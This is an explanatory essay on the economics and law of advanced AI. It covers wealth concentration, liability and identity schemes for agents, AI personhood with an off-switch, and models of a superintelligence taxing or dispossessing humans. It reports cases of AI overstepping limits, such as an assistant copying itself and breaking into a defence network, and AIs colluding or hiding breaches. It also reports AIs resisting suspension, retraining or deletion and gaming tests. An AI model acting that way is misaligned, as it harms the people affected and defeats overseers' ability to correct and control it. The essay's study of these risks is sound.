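Someone who lives on shares has less to fear from falling wages, at least at first. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the winter of 2025–26, considers what would happen if wages fell. It revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow unless governments redistribute wealth or some shock destroys it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated more hammers,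 each one earned less and wages rose. In rich countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

Once machines can do all the work, adding machines no longer requires more workers. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100 percent, so people's income would depend on what they own. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or are in debt. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house isn't useful for building or running robots.

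They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that the figure for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. So even if human owners kept everything they had, that would do little to protect most people.

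People would not all save at the same rate, and Trammell and Patel argue that those who started out rich and kept saving the most would eventually own almost everything. They are writing about rich families, but the argument applies just as well to AIs that can own property. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own 10 percent, and both earn 10 percent a year. Humans spend half of what they earn and AIs reinvest everything. After 47 years, humans are about ten times richer but own only half of the total. After 94 years, they are almost a hundred times richer and own a tenth. All of this happens without anyone breaking a contract or taking anything. The arithmetic is the same as in the market with rule-breaking agents, except that the AIs gain their share by saving more instead of by cheating.

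In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on human ownership. He argues that if AIs can't own property, it will be hard for them to do business and for the property system to keep working, but if they can, they will end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human property rights. He also quotes Kulveit mocking people who accept that their labour will lose its value but trust that private property "will always be sacred and human".

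The essay has drawn objections from several directions. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calls a world in which labour earns nothing a "knife-edge". He argues that until the economy reaches that point, workers still benefit from more capital, so a tax on capital would hurt them. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital because they see almost no other way to limit inequality in a fully automated economy. Both views could be right for different periods, in which case the timing of the tax would be very important.

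Others doubt that the essay's world could exist. Ben Thompson replied to it in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume that AI dominates everything while property law stays stable. The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing a similar prediction, suggests that AI might kill everyone or change society so much that ordinary property relations lose their meaning. But to show a contradiction, Thompson would have to argue that very capable AIs have no reason to keep property law, and Assadi gives several reasons why they might. The objection is better read as a warning that anyone who predicts stable property law under dominant AI needs to explain why the law would last.

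### How people could lose property lawfully

Someone who becomes a hundred times richer can still be worse off if the things they need rise in price even more. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may still live well, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Ordinary markets could cause an absolute loss. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms might stop maintaining supply chains that mainly served human customers.

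Whether this happens depends largely on how scarce natural resources become. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive no more than about 5 percent of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. But they expect it to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. People whose wealth grew more slowly than the price of land could then afford less and less land.

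A family that owned its land would gain from the rising price, unless the state taxed the land heavily. Suppose a family lives on 300 a year from its savings and owns a plot that a data centre would rent for 1,000 a year. At 5 percent interest, the untaxed plot is worth 20,000, because that sum would earn 1,000 a year. A tax on the rental value lowers the price in proportion.

| Share of the rental value taken in tax | Yearly tax bill | Price of the plot | Yearly income if the family sells |
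|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 200 | 16,000 | 800 |
| 95% | 950 | 1,000 | 50 |

At 20 percent, the family would struggle to pay and would probably leave, but much better off. At 95 percent, it would have to leave and would get almost nothing for the land. A tenant who couldn't match the data centre's rent would have to leave in every case, with no money from a sale.

This doesn't make a land tax a bad idea. Trammell and Patel point out that land, unlike other capital, can't move abroad to escape a tax, and that taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it exists. If the state paid out the 950 from this plot, it could give three families the 300 a year that this family lives on. The same law could feed people or drive them out, depending on who set the rate and who received the money.

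Those who stand to gain from a rule often have more influence over it than those who stand to lose. Suppose a change in the law would cost 1,000 people $1 each and bring ten firms $80 each. The people would lose $1,000 in total and the firms would gain only $800, but each firm would spend up to $80 to get the law changed, while no person would spend more than $1 to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. AI firms could do the same with far more money, whether humans or AIs owned them.

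English landowners did something similar with common land. From about 1760 to 1830, Parliament, which landowners dominated, passed acts that turned open fields and commons into private holdings. Many villagers lost grazing and other rights they had depended on. Historians still argue about how much enclosure raised farm output and how badly it hurt the poor. England as a whole later grew far richer, partly because industry needed workers, but people who lost their land to AIs might find no such demand for their work.

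Voters could in principle prevent all this. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier once high earnings are no longer needed to motivate hard work, as long as democracy lasts. They think it can last because people may have power through their ability to destroy things, even if they aren't needed to produce them. They hope people could keep enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. A state would probably try to suppress such a threat, and they don't explain how to prevent that.

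Capital could also leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes about ten years for the second country to have twice as much as the first. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes one year. Faster growth would therefore make it harder for any one country to tax AI wealth, even if its voters wanted to.

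### Who else would defend the rules

A firm that broke or bent the rules would face opposition from its victims and from every other firm and government with an interest in keeping those rules. A shipping company that stopped carrying freight to seize ports would lose its customers to rivals, while insurers, navies and other port owners tried to stop it. Each of these opponents could be run by misaligned AIs and still want the seizure to fail.

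Hendrycks proposes deliberately building something like this. In his "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, AIs with different goals would band together, with human help, to restrain any AI that tries to dominate the rest. He warns that it would work only if no member were stronger than all the others combined, and that the members might collude against humans. To guard against collusion, he would make AIs dependent on people, for example by designing them to function well only when people are thriving. But he expects competition to erode this dependence, because AIs without it would be more efficient.

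The reply is strongest where a rule protects everyone. Every shipping company wants a law against stealing cargo, so a thief would face many opponents. But a rule that homes must have electricity before data centres during a shortage protects only people and the firms that sell to them. Every data centre would gain if lawmakers repealed it, so none would have a reason to object.

Firms that sell to people are powerful today because human consumers account for most spending. Supermarkets, landlords and carmakers all have a stake in their customers being able to pay. If humans came to own only a tenth of the world's wealth, as in the example of the thrifty AIs, far fewer firms would have that stake. People would then depend more on the rules that AIs needed for themselves.

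## The case for new institutions that keep humans answerable

For now, humans write the rules and own the agents. Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists want to build institutions while that is still true, making a person or firm answerable for every AI agent so that victims have someone to sue.

Hadfield and Koh start with identity, because a court can't enforce a promise without knowing who made it. States created official identities for people long ago, often for their own purposes. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese state of Qin gave its people legal surnames, which made it easier to tax and conscript them. Athenians had to be registered citizens to own land or to enforce a contract in court. Firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, but AI agents have no comparable system.

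### Why identity and assets come first

Suppose an agent can gain 100 by breaking a contract, and the authorities detect one breach in four. The sanction must reach 400 to deter the breach, because only then does the average loss equal the gain. An agent that owns 50 can't lose more than that, so its average loss is 12.5. Even if it still had the 100 when the authorities caught it, a court could take only 150, and the average loss would be 37.5.

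A principal who owns at least 400 and has to answer for the agent would close the gap. A bond of 400, deposited in advance and lost if the agent breaks its promise, would also close it. Ordinary damages might not be enough, even against a rich defendant. If the victim lost 300 and the court awarded exactly that, the expected cost of the breach would be 75, and breaking the contract would still be profitable.

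Identity matters because detecting a breach means both noticing it and tracing it to the right party. If half of all breaches are noticed and half of those are traced correctly, one in four leads to a sanction. Better tracing reduces the sum that the principal or the bond has to cover.

| Breaches that somebody notices | Noticed breaches traced to the right party | Breaches that lead to a sanction | Sanction needed to deter a gain of 100 |
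|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 in 2 | 200 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 4 | 400 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 20 | 2,000 |
| 50% | none | none | no sum is enough |

The arithmetic assumes that the agent, or whoever controls it, weighs gains against losses. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI doesn't have to be conscious to do this. If it can plan towards a goal, it has reason to avoid an act whose punishment would set that goal back.

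### What each institution would catch

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to road safety. AI developers try to change how an agent behaves, as training does for drivers, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. The table lists the equivalents the paper proposes for agents and the records that Hadfield and Koh discuss. The checkers and breaches in it are examples.

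| Component | What it records or does | Who might check it | A breach it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or firm | A registry, and a court if someone sues | Fraud by an anonymous agent |
| Agent ID | Identifies the running copy and lists its certificates | The other party to a deal | One agent posing as another |
| Certification | States which tools an agent may use and how freely it may act | An independent tester | An agent exceeding its permissions |
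| Conduct record | Lists past breaches and judgments | Future trading partners | Repeated cheating |
| Oversight layer | Lets a person step in before or during an action | The user or a manager | A payment the user never wanted |
| Commitment device | Enforces a promise, for instance by holding a deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Failure to deliver |
| Incident report | Collects accounts of harm | The developer or a regulator | A fault that affects many users |
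| Rollback | Reverses an action | The service where the agent acted | A mistaken transfer |

Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's licence plate. Other drivers can see the plate without learning the owner's name, and an agent's registration could likewise stay private until someone had a legal reason to look it up. Identity binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as thousands of users, for example to swing an online vote. Someone might remove a label attached to an agent's output, so they suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the information instead.

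Companies already have technical systems that let agents identify themselves and exchange messages. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that these systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. For example, a log might prove that an agent was allowed to send a payment without showing who has to refund it. The paper proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or firm, and having software check the agent's actions in real time against machine-readable contracts.

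This could make enforcement much faster. A program can check whether a payment arrived by noon, and could release a deposit if it did not. It is harder to check automatically whether a report was of reasonable quality, so the parties might need a human judge. A deposit or a rollback would limit the damage while the judge decided.

Certificates can also determine which agents a business may turn away. Suppose a customer wants her agent to shop through her account at an online store. If the store can refuse all agents, it can wait until she and the agent's maker have spent money on the arrangement and then demand a share of the benefit. They will foresee this and invest less. If the store has to admit every agent, makers have too little reason to prevent harm to the store and its other customers. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose requiring stores to admit certified agents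 but letting them refuse the rest. This rule does better than either extreme in their simulations, though they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real dispute.

Hadfield and Koh suggest licensing AI agents to do work such as law or finance, much as governments license people. Testing a finished model may reveal too little, so an inspector might have to know how the company trained it, which is usually a trade secret. Companies could also manipulate what they showed the inspector, as banks have gamed the stress tests regulators use to judge their safety.

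Conduct records would extend the reputation system that merchants used, but only if agents can't escape them. Suppose a bad record would cost an agent 150 in lost business. If its owner can register a clean copy under a new name for 5, the bad record costs only 5. Charging more for new names would help but also burden honest newcomers. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which participants can tamper with their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down when the players are long-lived, but can sometimes survive when they last for a moderate time. In the repeated game between the buyer and the seller, by contrast, a longer future made honesty easier to sustain.

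Many of these institutions will do little until they are common. Chan and colleagues note that an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, whereas a firm can benefit from oversight and rollbacks even if nobody else adopts them. Firms therefore have reason to start with the measures that protect themselves, and may need legal pressure to adopt those that mainly protect others.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

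Most of these measures do little to stop a principal who wants the agent to break the law and expects to get away with it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to obey human laws. In an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe defined such a system as one that rigorously follows a set of human rules as though they applied to it as they do to a person. The system would follow those rules whether or not its principal wanted it to.

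In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives agents any of its power, someone should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. Such an agent would be the opposite of the one Hendrycks imagined, whose owner tells it only not to get caught. It might also preserve a check on governments that Kulveit and colleagues feared losing, the ability of officials and soldiers to refuse orders.

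*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the framework's main innovation as making agents legal actors without making them legal persons, so that they would have legal duties but not the full rights of a person. An agent that owned nothing still could not pay a court judgment, so its obedience would have to come from its design. A tester could look for disobedience, but a capable agent might behave differently once the test was over.

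Developers would also need a reason to build agents that obey the law. If customers preferred agents that did whatever they were told, a developer that insisted on obedience to the law would lose business unless its rivals had to do the same. Obedience also would not protect people from a law that AI firms had lobbied to change.

### Copies, deletions and shared blame

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out small, cheap agents to probe the router. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and no company or user claims the AI that approved the plan. The other AIs report that they kept to their instructions.

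A court would first have to connect the intrusion to the people responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. To deter the AIs themselves, it would also have to work out which of them shared goals and should count as one agent, which they call "thick" identity. A human wrongdoer has one body, so the police can be fairly sure that the person they fine is the one who benefits from the crime. If a court took money from one of 18 identical programs, the others might not care, or they might care a great deal if they all wanted the same thing.

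Copying also weakens bonds. A bond of 400 is enough to deter one agent from taking 100, but if ten copies cheat under the same bond, they gain 1,000 and lose at most 400. Deletion removes the prospect of future business that kept the buyer and seller honest. An agent that exists for only one task has a discount factor of 0, so a bad reputation can't hurt the agent, but it can still hurt a principal who is easy to identify.

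*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) showed how much depends on the legal meaning of a copy. In a simulation, 16 providers and 16 exact copies of their route-planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 prepaid tasks. The simulation ran the same scenario under three sets of rules.

| Legal status of a copy | Who has to do the task | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
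|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The supplier that takes it on | That supplier | 40 |
| Licensed capacity of the original | A temporary worker with no account | The original provider | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| Successor of the original | The original and its copies together | Whichever of them does it | 40 |

The software did the same work in the same way each time, and completed every task. But suppose a task had failed and a court had awarded the customer 400. If the copy were a new supplier, it might owe the money but have nothing to pay it with. If it were licensed capacity, the duty would rest on a temporary worker that had no account and had disappeared, unless the law also held the original provider liable. If it were a successor, the customer could claim against the whole family of copies, but the newest copy would have inherited the family's commitment without its money.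 The simulation did not test such failures, or whether different rules would change the agents' incentives.

Split ownership of an AI agent can leave no firm with enough reason to prevent a breach. Suppose one firm trained the model, a second adapted it, a third ran it and a fourth gave it instructions. If a breach has a one in four chance of being detected, and a court would divide a sanction of 400 equally among the firms, each expects to pay 25 and the four together expect to pay 100. A precaution that costs 40 and prevents the breach is therefore worth buying for the group, but not for any one firm. If the law made one registered firm liable for the whole sum, that firm would buy the precaution, and could use contracts to recover some of the cost from the others.

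### Who answers today

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI systems are legal objects wherever the law has addressed their status. A victim can sue people and companies, such as the maker or the user, but not the software. American courts do hear cases with names like *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but in these the courts decide who may possess the object and don't hold it responsible for anything.

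Companies have tried to blame their software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, an American court let a claim proceed that Workday, rather than the AI software it sells for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent.

Holding the principal liable is the simplest of the three legal designs because it mostly builds on existing law, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing rules will be enough. Courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and an employer or other principal is usually liable only for what its agent had real or apparent authority to do. If a user tells an agent to "make $1 million" and it defrauds somebody, the user may argue that the fraud was unforeseeable and outside the agent's authority.

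Blycha and colleagues think that courts should often reject that defence. The law generally requires that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so anyone who deploys one should know that it might do the same. This seems right for companies that deploy powerful agents, but less convincing for a household that accepted an offer of faster internet. Strict liability, which applies even to careful defendants, would settle the question, though Blycha and colleagues warn that firms might avoid using agents if they couldn't manage or insure against the cost.

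### Letting a company run by AIs own things

A second design, which Arbel and colleagues call an A-corp, would give AIs a limited form of legal personhood through a company. Humans would own the company and AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace the act to the company and its human owners. The AI in charge could give its subordinates narrower permissions, much as a manager might let an employee order supplies but not sell the building.

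They expect this to solve the problem of telling AIs apart without anyone inspecting the AIs' goals. Because the company would hold the money and computing power that AIs need, its managers would have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own. Companies that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and a fine would make those goals harder to achieve.

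But the scheme would work better for contracts, where the other side can insist on seeing an AI's certificate, than for hacking or theft, where the AI has no reason to present it. It also relies on AIs being unable to get computing power any other way. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that AI models may be able to copy themselves and keep running without access to a data centre. An AI that could do this would not lose everything when its company went bankrupt.

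The company could also be judgment-proof, as human companies sometimes are. If its owners left only 50 in its account, it would face the same expected loss of 12.5 as the agent in the first example. The law could require the company to keep a minimum reserve or buy insurance. Arbel and colleagues would hold the human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so the design still partly depends on suing people.

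### Personhood with an off-switch

The third design goes much further. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what the law should do if an AI became so much like a person that a state recognised it as a natural person, the status that humans have. Unlike a corporation, which a state creates and can dissolve, a natural person has basic rights that the state can't revoke. Alexander and Simon don't think present systems qualify, and they don't call for anyone to build AIs that would.

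Alexander and Simon argue that an AI with a right to exist could still be switched off, though several prominent critics of AI rights worry that such a right would outlaw this. Switching off an AI need not destroy it. If its weights and current state are saved, someone can start it again later, so suspension restricts its liberty but not its right to go on existing. The law already restricts people's liberty to protect others, as in quarantine. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which suggests that storage is affordable.

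They imagine a trusted monitoring AI, without personhood, that could quickly suspend any AI person showing signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. The suspended AI would have a representative it had chosen in advance, and it could appeal. The board would reconsider long suspensions at set intervals, and the government might have to show each time that the danger remained. An AI that had already done serious harm would go to trial, where the standard of proof would be higher and the penalty might be permanent deletion.

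Acting first and holding the hearing later would help human institutions keep up with fast software. But suspending someone for what they might do is controversial even with humans, as Alexander and Simon acknowledge. The caseload could also be very large. If there were a million AI persons and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand each month, the board would have 1,000 needless cases a month, on top of the real ones.

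They also think an AI would have less reason to resist suspension than deletion. Suppose it values its continued existence at 100, and resisting gives it a 30 percent chance of escape but otherwise ends in deletion. Resisting is then worth 30 on average. The AI would resist certain deletion, which is worth 0, but accept a suspension with an 80 percent chance of restoration, which is worth 80. It would do better to resist suspension if it thought the chance of restoration was below 30 percent.

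This is less reassuring if the board will restore the AI only after retraining it, because Salib and Goldstein expect a misaligned AI to resist retraining too. Alexander and Simon accept that compulsory retraining would be controversial and want courts to examine it closely. They would also expect an AI to show some moral alignment before it qualified as a person. Systems that nobody could align would probably have no such rights, and Alexander and Simon presume that these systems would resist an off-switch.

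| | Liable principal | Company run by AIs | Natural personhood with an off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a victim can sue | The person or firm behind the agent | The company, and sometimes its human owners | The AI |
| What the AI could lose | Nothing of its own | The resources it works with | Its liberty, and perhaps its existence |
| Who can stop it | Its owner, at will | The state, by dissolving the company | A monitor at once, then a review board |

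Alexander and Simon say that a company run by AIs poses no off-switch problem because the state can dissolve it. The state does have that legal power, but dissolving a company does not stop its software. Someone would also have to find and seize the computers running it, including any that the company did not own.

### States that have ruled out AI personhood

Some American states have already barred AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and at least five other states have considered one. Tennessee's position is unclear because AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed such a bill, but The Regulatory Review still listed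 Tennessee's bill as pending on 29 June.

*States rush to deny AI personhood*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that supporters of bans on AI personhood worry companies would use it to avoid responsibility. The worry is reasonable, since a company could blame an AI for millions in harm that the AI could not pay for. But a law could recognise AIs as persons and still make their owners liable. An article in The Regulatory Review calls the bans premature and too categorical.

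The bans are compatible with liability for principals and would rule out natural personhood for AIs. Their effect on A-corps is less clear. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would stop AI systems from counting as persons but would not change the status of any other entity that state law recognises as a legal person, so a human-owned company might still count as one even if AIs made its decisions. Company law is another obstacle, as Arbel and colleagues note. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, which excludes AIs.

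### The price of giving an AI something to lose

If an AI agent is property, its owner can stop it, but it has no assets for a court to take. Fining an agent can be worthwhile if it has assets, but those assets also give it power, so Salib and Goldstein would limit how it could spend them.

More wealth does not always make a fine more effective. If a fine can take everything an agent owns, an agent with 400 has no reason to break a contract for 100 when the authorities catch one breach in four. Suppose the agent grows to own 4,000 and spends some of its income on hiding its breaches, so that the authorities catch only one in fifty. Its expected loss falls to 80, so the breach is now profitable even though the agent has ten times as much to lose.

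A bond could give an agent something to lose without giving it more power, because the agent could forfeit the money but not spend it. If the principal paid the bond, the principal would bear the loss, and the agent would care only if forfeiture also stopped its work. A registry could do this by suspending the agent until someone replaced the money. Alternatively, the agent could build up the bond from its own wages and collect it on retirement, but this would work only on an agent that still wanted something after it stopped working. In either case, the bondholder would have to be able to keep the money even from an agent or owner rich enough to fight for its return.

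## Whether strong parties spare weaker ones when no court can stop them

Registries, bonds and review boards can restrain an AI only if the people running them are strong enough to resist it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers what might happen if they are not. He grants the assumptions that most worry AI safety researchers, namely that a superintelligence wants resources, gives no weight to human welfare and may be far stronger than any government. He argues that it might still leave people a good part of what they have, because it would gain more that way.

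In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four models, weakening the humans' position each time, and asks when the AI would choose not to steal.

### Punishment, escape, taxes and credit

In the first model, a government can still punish the AI. Stealing zinc is worth more to the AI than buying it if the theft goes unpunished, and less if it is punished. People will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than tolerating it. If the theft harms them by 40 and punishing it would harm them by 30, they punish, and an AI that foresees this pays for its zinc. If punishing would harm them by 50, they let the theft go, so the AI steals. Thompson considers a single theft in isolation. A government that expected many more might accept a harm of 50 to punish the first.

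Next, suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, no government can punish them, and people can move some of their production between territories. Each AI can take everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. Say it gains 100 by taking everything, 40 in each period if it skims, and 10 in each period after people have left. With a discount factor of δ, skimming forever is worth 40/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when δ is two thirds or more. Thompson's general condition is δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s), where S is the gain from taking everything, T is the gain per period from skimming, and s is the gain per period after people have left.

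The AI never pays for zinc in this model, because skimming is always cheaper. Escaping to a rival helps people only if the rival takes less than the local AI would. Thompson assumes it does, and suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. Escape also protects only what people can carry, which excludes a zinc mine.

In the third model, people have nowhere else to go, because one AI has outgrown its rivals or the rivals have colluded. Thompson thinks this AI would still tax people instead of taking everything, since people who expect to lose all their zinc stop producing it. The condition is the same as for skimming, except that s now stands for what the AI could take from people who had lost their reason to work. The AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share if that encouraged people to produce more.

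Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against proposals to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future, since such an AI would have little reason to leave people anything. But his warning applies to an AI that already has power, and one that cared only about the next hour might never bother to take it.

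Even a patient AI might take everything if it had good uses for the proceeds, because it could put seized zinc into new factories today instead of waiting for next year's taxes. With the numbers above and one period per year, the AI would do better to take everything at once if its investments grew by more than 50 percent a year.

Thompson's last model gives the AI a single chance to take what it wants, perhaps because other AIs may soon push it aside. He adapted it from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more then has to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the zinc will be worth 60 to the AI after subtracting the price, and the AI could earn 30 now by ignoring people and doing other work. It will pay if it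 values zinc delivered later at least half as much as zinc today.

In this model, people keep their promise because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson leaves out the cost of the work. Suppose the AI advanced 50 for an order that cost 20 to fill, and could recover only 5 from people who broke their promise. They would do better to keep the money, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay. Thompson also assumes that the AI can't force people to work, but discusses enslavement separately, arguing that a patient AI would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that raised their output. An AI with only one chance to take from people has no such long-term interest.

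| Situation | What a restrained AI does | When it holds back | What people get if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish | Buys | Punishing costs less than the theft | They lose the zinc |
| Humans can move to a rival AI | Skims | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | They lose everything once, then a smaller share each period |
| One AI rules | Taxes | The same | They lose everything in every period |
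| The AI has one chance to take | Pays in advance | Later delivery is worth enough to it | They live at subsistence |

Thompson says human welfare worsens at each step, but the last model doesn't fit that pattern. People are worse off being skimmed than being paid, and worse off still being taxed with no escape, because they lose more if restraint fails. But when an AI with no future pays in advance, people receive the highest payoff in the model, the same one they receive when a government can punish theft. In theory, this leaves them better off than they would be under a patient ruler.

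He also concludes that the worst outcome needs three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But one cause could produce several of these conditions. An AI strong enough to ignore governments, for example, is probably also strong enough to stop people from leaving. If each condition had an independent 20 percent chance, all three would occur together less than 1 percent of the time. If the first still had a 20 percent chance but made the second 80 percent likely, and both together made the third 50 percent likely, the chance of all three would be 8 percent.

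### When the land is worth more without the people

Thompson took the argument for a restrained ruler from the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote in 1993 about why some dictators do less damage than others. A ruler who controls a whole economy has what Olson called an encompassing interest in it, so he bears part of any loss of output.

Suppose people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by one unit. At a tax rate of t, output is 100(1 − t), and the ruler collects 100t(1 − t).

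| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most at a tax rate of 50 percent, when the ruler and the people each get 25. Cutting the rate to 40 percent reduces the ruler's revenue by 1 and leaves the people with 11 more. Even a slight fondness for the people, or a slight fear of revolt, could therefore make a large difference to how they live. If they needed 30 to survive, the ruler could tax at about 45 percent, keep them alive and still collect 24.8.

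But people use land and energy that the ruler might use for something else. If that land and energy could bring the ruler more than 25 without the people, the ruler gains by getting rid of the people. This can happen even when it makes the world poorer, because the ruler ignores the 25 that the people keep. If the land and energy would yield 40 without the people, getting rid of the people lowers total output from 50 to 40 but raises the ruler's income from 25 to 40.

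For an AI ruler, the alternative to taxing people on the land would probably improve quickly. Suppose data centres and robots on that land would yield only 2 today, but their yield doubles every two years. If tax revenue stayed constant, the yield would overtake it in a little over seven years. If people's own output doubled just as often, perhaps because the AI gave them better tools, tax revenue would keep pace and the yield would never overtake it. Resistance could also delay the ruler by making the land costly to clear. If clearing it cost 100 once, and the ruler's discount factor were 0.95 a year, the ruler would wait until the land could yield about 30. With constant tax revenue, this would take only six months longer.

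Thompson's main answer is comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein also rely on. It explains why an AI might leave the zinc mining to people, but not why it would leave them the land. An AI ruler could, for example, move people to land that had no better use. They would still pay some tax there, but how well they lived would depend on how much poor land the AI left them.

He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to do less damage, if the two sides could agree on terms and enforce them cheaply. He adds that greater damage gives people more reason to find a way to pay. But it doesn't make them more able to pay. If the AI wanted something people already owned, it could take it, so they would have to offer something they had yet to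 produce, and an AI that needs nothing from them may not want that.

### When American settlers bought land and when they took it

The United States faced a similar choice when its settlers wanted Native American nations' land. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explains the outcome by the relative costs of fighting and negotiating.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to a tribe. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning, and the war costs the settlers 30 and the tribe 20. Fighting is worth an average of 20 to the settlers and 10 to the tribe, so both do better if the settlers buy the land for any price between 10 and 80.

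| Settlers' chance of winning | War's cost to settlers | Most the settlers would pay | Least the tribe would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| 90% | 5 | 15 | Nothing |
| 90% | 0, because others pay | 10 | Nothing |

As the settlers get stronger, trade can continue, but the price falls towards zero. Wood (1992) argued in *The elasticity of force* that in actual treaties, the government had used its military strength to pay less for Indian land. Eventually, trade may stop. If making a treaty cost the settlers 12, they would still negotiate in the second row, because getting the land for nothing would leave them 88 and war is worth 85. They would fight in the third row, where war is worth 90.

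According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, Anderson and McChesney found that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. Before the army grew in the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives another reason from the same research. Eastern tribes farmed and had clear claims to their land, whereas Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it harder to establish who could sell which land.

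*Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* (Benson 2006) applied the same model to warfare among the Plains peoples and found that the uneven arrival of horses and guns helped explain shifts from trading to raiding. The tribes that got horses first had an advantage because they could fight more easily. But equal weapons did not guarantee peace. Around 1325, long before horses or guns reached the region, attackers massacred about 500 villagers at Crow Creek, in what is now South Dakota.

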